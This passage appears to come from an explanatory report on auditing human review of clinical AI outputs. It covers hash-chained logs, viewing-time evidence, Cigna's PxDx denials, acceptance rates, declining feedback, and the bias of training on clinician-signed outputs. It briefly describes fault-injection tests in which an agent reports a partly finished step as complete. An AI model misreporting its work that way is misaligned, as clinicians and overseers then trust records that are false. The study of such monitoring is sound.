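The matching hashes that *Scrybe* says guarantee a "trustworthy audit trail" guarantee only that nobody has altered the entries since the software stored the hashes. An entry can still be false from the start. If a colleague signs the pneumonia letter from the ward doctor's open session, the audit trail names the ward doctor as the signer and the hashes still match.

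An event that nobody logged leaves no trace in the chain. Suppose the pharmacist had telephoned the ward doctor to remind her about the X-ray, but nobody logged the call. The chain would still be unbroken. Numbering the entries would expose a deleted entry, but it would not reveal the call, which never had one.

ClinGuard reduces the problem for actions that pass through it. It authorises no change unless it can write to the ledger, so these actions cannot go ahead unrecorded. But a ledger failure also stops legitimate work, and if staff then turn to the telephone or fax machine, the log does not record what they do.

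Checking audit trail entries against a second source can expose some false ones. Wu and colleagues injected faults, including a partly finished step that the agent reported as complete. With synthetic patients, the software caught this fault in at least 99% of cases. However, the researchers derived the faults from the software's own rules, so the result does not show how many real false reports it would catch. A hospital could similarly compare its log of printed medicines leaflets with the printer's records.

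### Viewing time and clicks

Managers who want evidence that doctors read what they sign usually check viewing time. A short viewing time can cast serious doubt on a review, but no viewing time, however long, can confirm that the doctor read the document. A 600-word letter takes about two minutes and 24 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. If the ward doctor had the letter open for 20 seconds, she almost certainly did not read all of it then, although she may have read it earlier or on paper. If she had it open for five minutes, she may have read it twice or spent four of those minutes talking to a nurse.

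The viewing time is partly an assumption. A log records actions such as opening a note or clicking on a result, and an analyst has to decide what happened in between. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, point out that a three-minute gap could mean that the clinician was reading or had stepped away. An analyst who counts any gap of up to five minutes as active use would record that gap as three minutes of reading, while one who stops counting after one minute would record one minute.

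Rule and colleagues reviewed 102 articles that used audit logs, and only eight reported any validation of their measures. The articles used seven different sets of clock times to define "after hours". Many relied on figures that the record software's vendor had calculated, and researchers have complained that vendors change these without notice and don't explain how they derive them. A hospital that disciplined a doctor based on a vendor's dashboard might be unable to explain how the software calculated her number.

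*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared audit log times with those recorded by observers at 101 clinic visits. For the physician's login, which observers recorded in 76 visits, the average difference was 0.2 (presumably minutes), but in at least a quarter of those visits the two times differed by a minute or more. Errors of that size hardly affect an estimate of how long the average visit lasts, but they are far too large for deciding whether one doctor spent 10 seconds or 50 on one output.

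*Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* calls direct observation the gold standard for checking audit log data. But even an observer who confirms that a doctor was at the screen when the log recorded a click can't see whether she was thinking about the letter.

Clicks have similar limits. Opening the chart entry behind a statement is better evidence of checking than leaving the letter open, because the doctor had to choose to do it. A click that the software requires before signing is much weaker evidence, since everyone who signs has to make it. Once doctors learn that managers count opened sources, opening a source also loses much of its value as evidence.

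### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known use of timing data to challenge a review process comes from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the American insurer Cigna. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. According to former employees, when a claim didn't match, one of Cigna's doctors signed the denial as part of a batch without opening the patient's file. PxDx uses a matching list rather than a learned model, but as in clinician review of medical AI, a doctor signs off on a computer's output.

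Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Some reviews may have taken longer than the average, but at most 6,000 requests, or 2%, could have received a full minute, even if the doctors had spent no time on the rest. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

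The figure covers only the time recorded in the documents, so it would omit any time a doctor spent studying a case elsewhere. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment.

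Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter signed by a Cigna medical director refusing to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The first letter had a genuine signature and looked like any other medical decision, but van Terheyden could not tell from it that the director had denied about 60,000 claims that month.

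Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of their case to continue. At this early stage, the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its directors did so because they used the system. The judge held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, if the allegations were true, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

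In the same ruling, three of the patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx because the court accepted the absence of certain letters as proof that the system had not handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had no such letters on file for these patients. The patients argued that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of it. The court's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence before it, but patients in this position depend on the company's own records to show what the company did. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that other insurers have also denied that an algorithm handled a plaintiff's claim, and that proving otherwise can be difficult.

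The allegations have not yet gone to trial. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies even that PxDx is an "algorithm". In an earlier filing, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it the two sides asked to set October 29 as the date for the patients' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

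### Why acceptance is not accuracy

Few hospitals will find anything as stark as 1.2 seconds in their logs. They are more likely to find a high acceptance rate (the share of outputs that reviewers sign unchanged), which a vendor may present as a measure of quality.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error. Reviewers catch half of the errors and change nothing else. They accept 950 outputs, including 50 that are wrong. The acceptance rate is 95%, but only 90% of the model's outputs were correct.

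If the reviewers became more careful and caught all 100 errors, the acceptance rate would fall to 90%. If they stopped reading, it would rise to 100%. A manager who wants the rate to go up will therefore be pleased when review gets worse. The same 95% also fits very different models:

| Outputs with an error | Share of errors caught | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
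| 50 | 100% | 950 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 950 | 50 |
| 500 | 10% | 950 | 450 |

If every change was a justified correction, the hospital can conclude that at least 5% of the outputs had errors. In practice many changes concern style, so the acceptance rate does not establish even that minimum. It also does not show what share of errors reviewers catch, which the hospital can estimate by planting errors or having outputs independently re-reviewed.

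A sudden change in the acceptance rate is still worth investigating. ClinGuard raises an alarm when its checking software approves every proposal and the rules haven't changed recently. Wu and colleagues expect few rejections once an agent fits a ward's procedures, so they also compare the pattern of verdicts with that ward's own baseline. A hospital could monitor its doctors' acceptance rates in the same way. It would notice if doctors on a ward stopped objecting, but not if they had been careless from the start, because the baseline would already reflect that.

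### Falling feedback at a Louvain hospital

Complaints and ratings are no more reliable as a measure, because people stop sending them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, that clinicians use mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. After the hospital opened it to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months.

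The volume of feedback fell after the pilot, even though the assistant handled about six times as many conversations a month. The number of comments per conversation therefore fell to less than about a sixth of what it had been. Griot and colleagues conclude that routine use reduces voluntary reporting and that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

Their explanation is plausible, since pilot users tend to be enthusiasts who know the developers want their feedback. Later users may also have had less to complain about. Feedback counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so a hospital whose error reports fell in the months after launch could easily mistake users' fatigue for an improvement in the system.

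### Accepted outputs as labels

Developers have reason to reuse clinician-signed outputs as reference labels, because a hospital produces thousands of them a week and independent expert labels are expensive. But any errors the clinicians missed are then treated as correct answers.

If reviewers catch and properly correct half of the 100 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the signed set contains 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. A developer then uses this set to compare the old model with a new one that is always right. The old model scores 95%, because it matches the signed set on the 900 outputs it got right and on the 50 errors that reviewers missed. The new model also scores 95%, because it matches the 950 right answers but is marked wrong wherever the signed answer is wrong.

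If *e* is the old model's error rate and *c* the reviewers' catch rate, the old model scores 1 − *e* × *c* and the perfect model scores 1 − *e* × (1 − *c*). With *e* at 10%:

| Catch rate | Score of the old model | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% |

When reviewers catch fewer than half of a model's errors, that model ranks higher on the test than one that makes none. A catch rate that low is plausible, since doctors in the paediatric emergency trial caught only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. The calculation assumes that each output has one right answer, which is more realistic for a drug's status than for the wording of a letter.

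Training a model on signed outputs carries a related risk. A model can often average out random mistakes in its training data, but the mistakes left after review are not random, because reviewers remove the ones that look wrong. In the paediatric trial, wrongly expanded abbreviations made up half of the errors in the drafts and four-fifths of those in the signed records. The same wrong expansion would recur across such records, so a model trained on them would probably learn it. Its next drafts would then contain more of the errors that doctors tend to miss.

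Storing how each label arose is better than training only on outputs that reviewers changed, which would avoid the unread acceptances but overrepresent difficult cases and doctors with strong views on style. An unchanged acceptance, a correction with a reason and an answer written without seeing the draft differ greatly in strength as evidence. For testing, a few hundred answers written without seeing the draft, on randomly chosen cases, may be more useful than 100,000 signatures.

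### Investigation, defence and blame

After a patient has come to harm, detailed logs can help investigators find out which step went wrong, as they could in the apixaban case. The log can also protect a careful doctor. If a family accuses her of ignoring the bleeding, the entries at 09:36 and 09:40 are good evidence that she looked it up and acted on it. Without them, she could offer only her own account, months later, of how she handled one letter among hundreds.

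The argument against signed logs is that they always provide a name to blame. In the case of the missing X-ray, the developers built a model that omits follow-up tests, the hospital bought it, and a manager decided how many letters a doctor should clear in a morning. The log records none of those decisions next to the letter, but it records the ward doctor's signature to the second. This can lead readers to conclude that she caused the error just because hers is the last name on the list.

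Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error depends on whether she could have caught it. In some cases she could not, for instance if the laboratory had filed another patient's result in the chart. In others the error was visible, but most doctors would have missed it. When about two-thirds of physicians miss an error, as they did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, blaming the one on duty does not protect the next patient. A hospital that has measured its own catch rates can use them to support this argument. The same data may embarrass the hospital, because they show that it relied on a check it knew was weak.

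Fear of blame may also change how doctors use the software. A doctor who expects lawyers to read the log has a reason to open every source, scroll to the end of every letter and write "reviewed in full" in every comment box. Opening and closing 50 links at one second each takes less than a minute and leaves 50 entries that look like diligence. These clicks take time from real checking and make the log less useful, because it becomes harder to tell a careful doctor's entries from a frightened one's. It is uncertain how common this would be, but two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment acknowledged that concern about liability can affect decisions.

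The Cigna documents suggest that what a log records matters more here than its length. They showed how many cases each doctor cleared and how fast, which turned attention from individual signatures to the company that had designed the process. A hospital could likewise record how long the doctor's queue was, how many letters she had signed that hour and whether the source documents were available on her screen. Investigators could then ask whether anyone could have done the job properly under those conditions.

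Such entries would help the ward doctor only if she could obtain them. The hospital keeps the log, and its interests may differ from hers in a dispute over the missing X-ray. A copy of the latest hash kept outside the hospital protects her as well as the patient, because the hospital could not later alter the record of her workload without leaving evidence.
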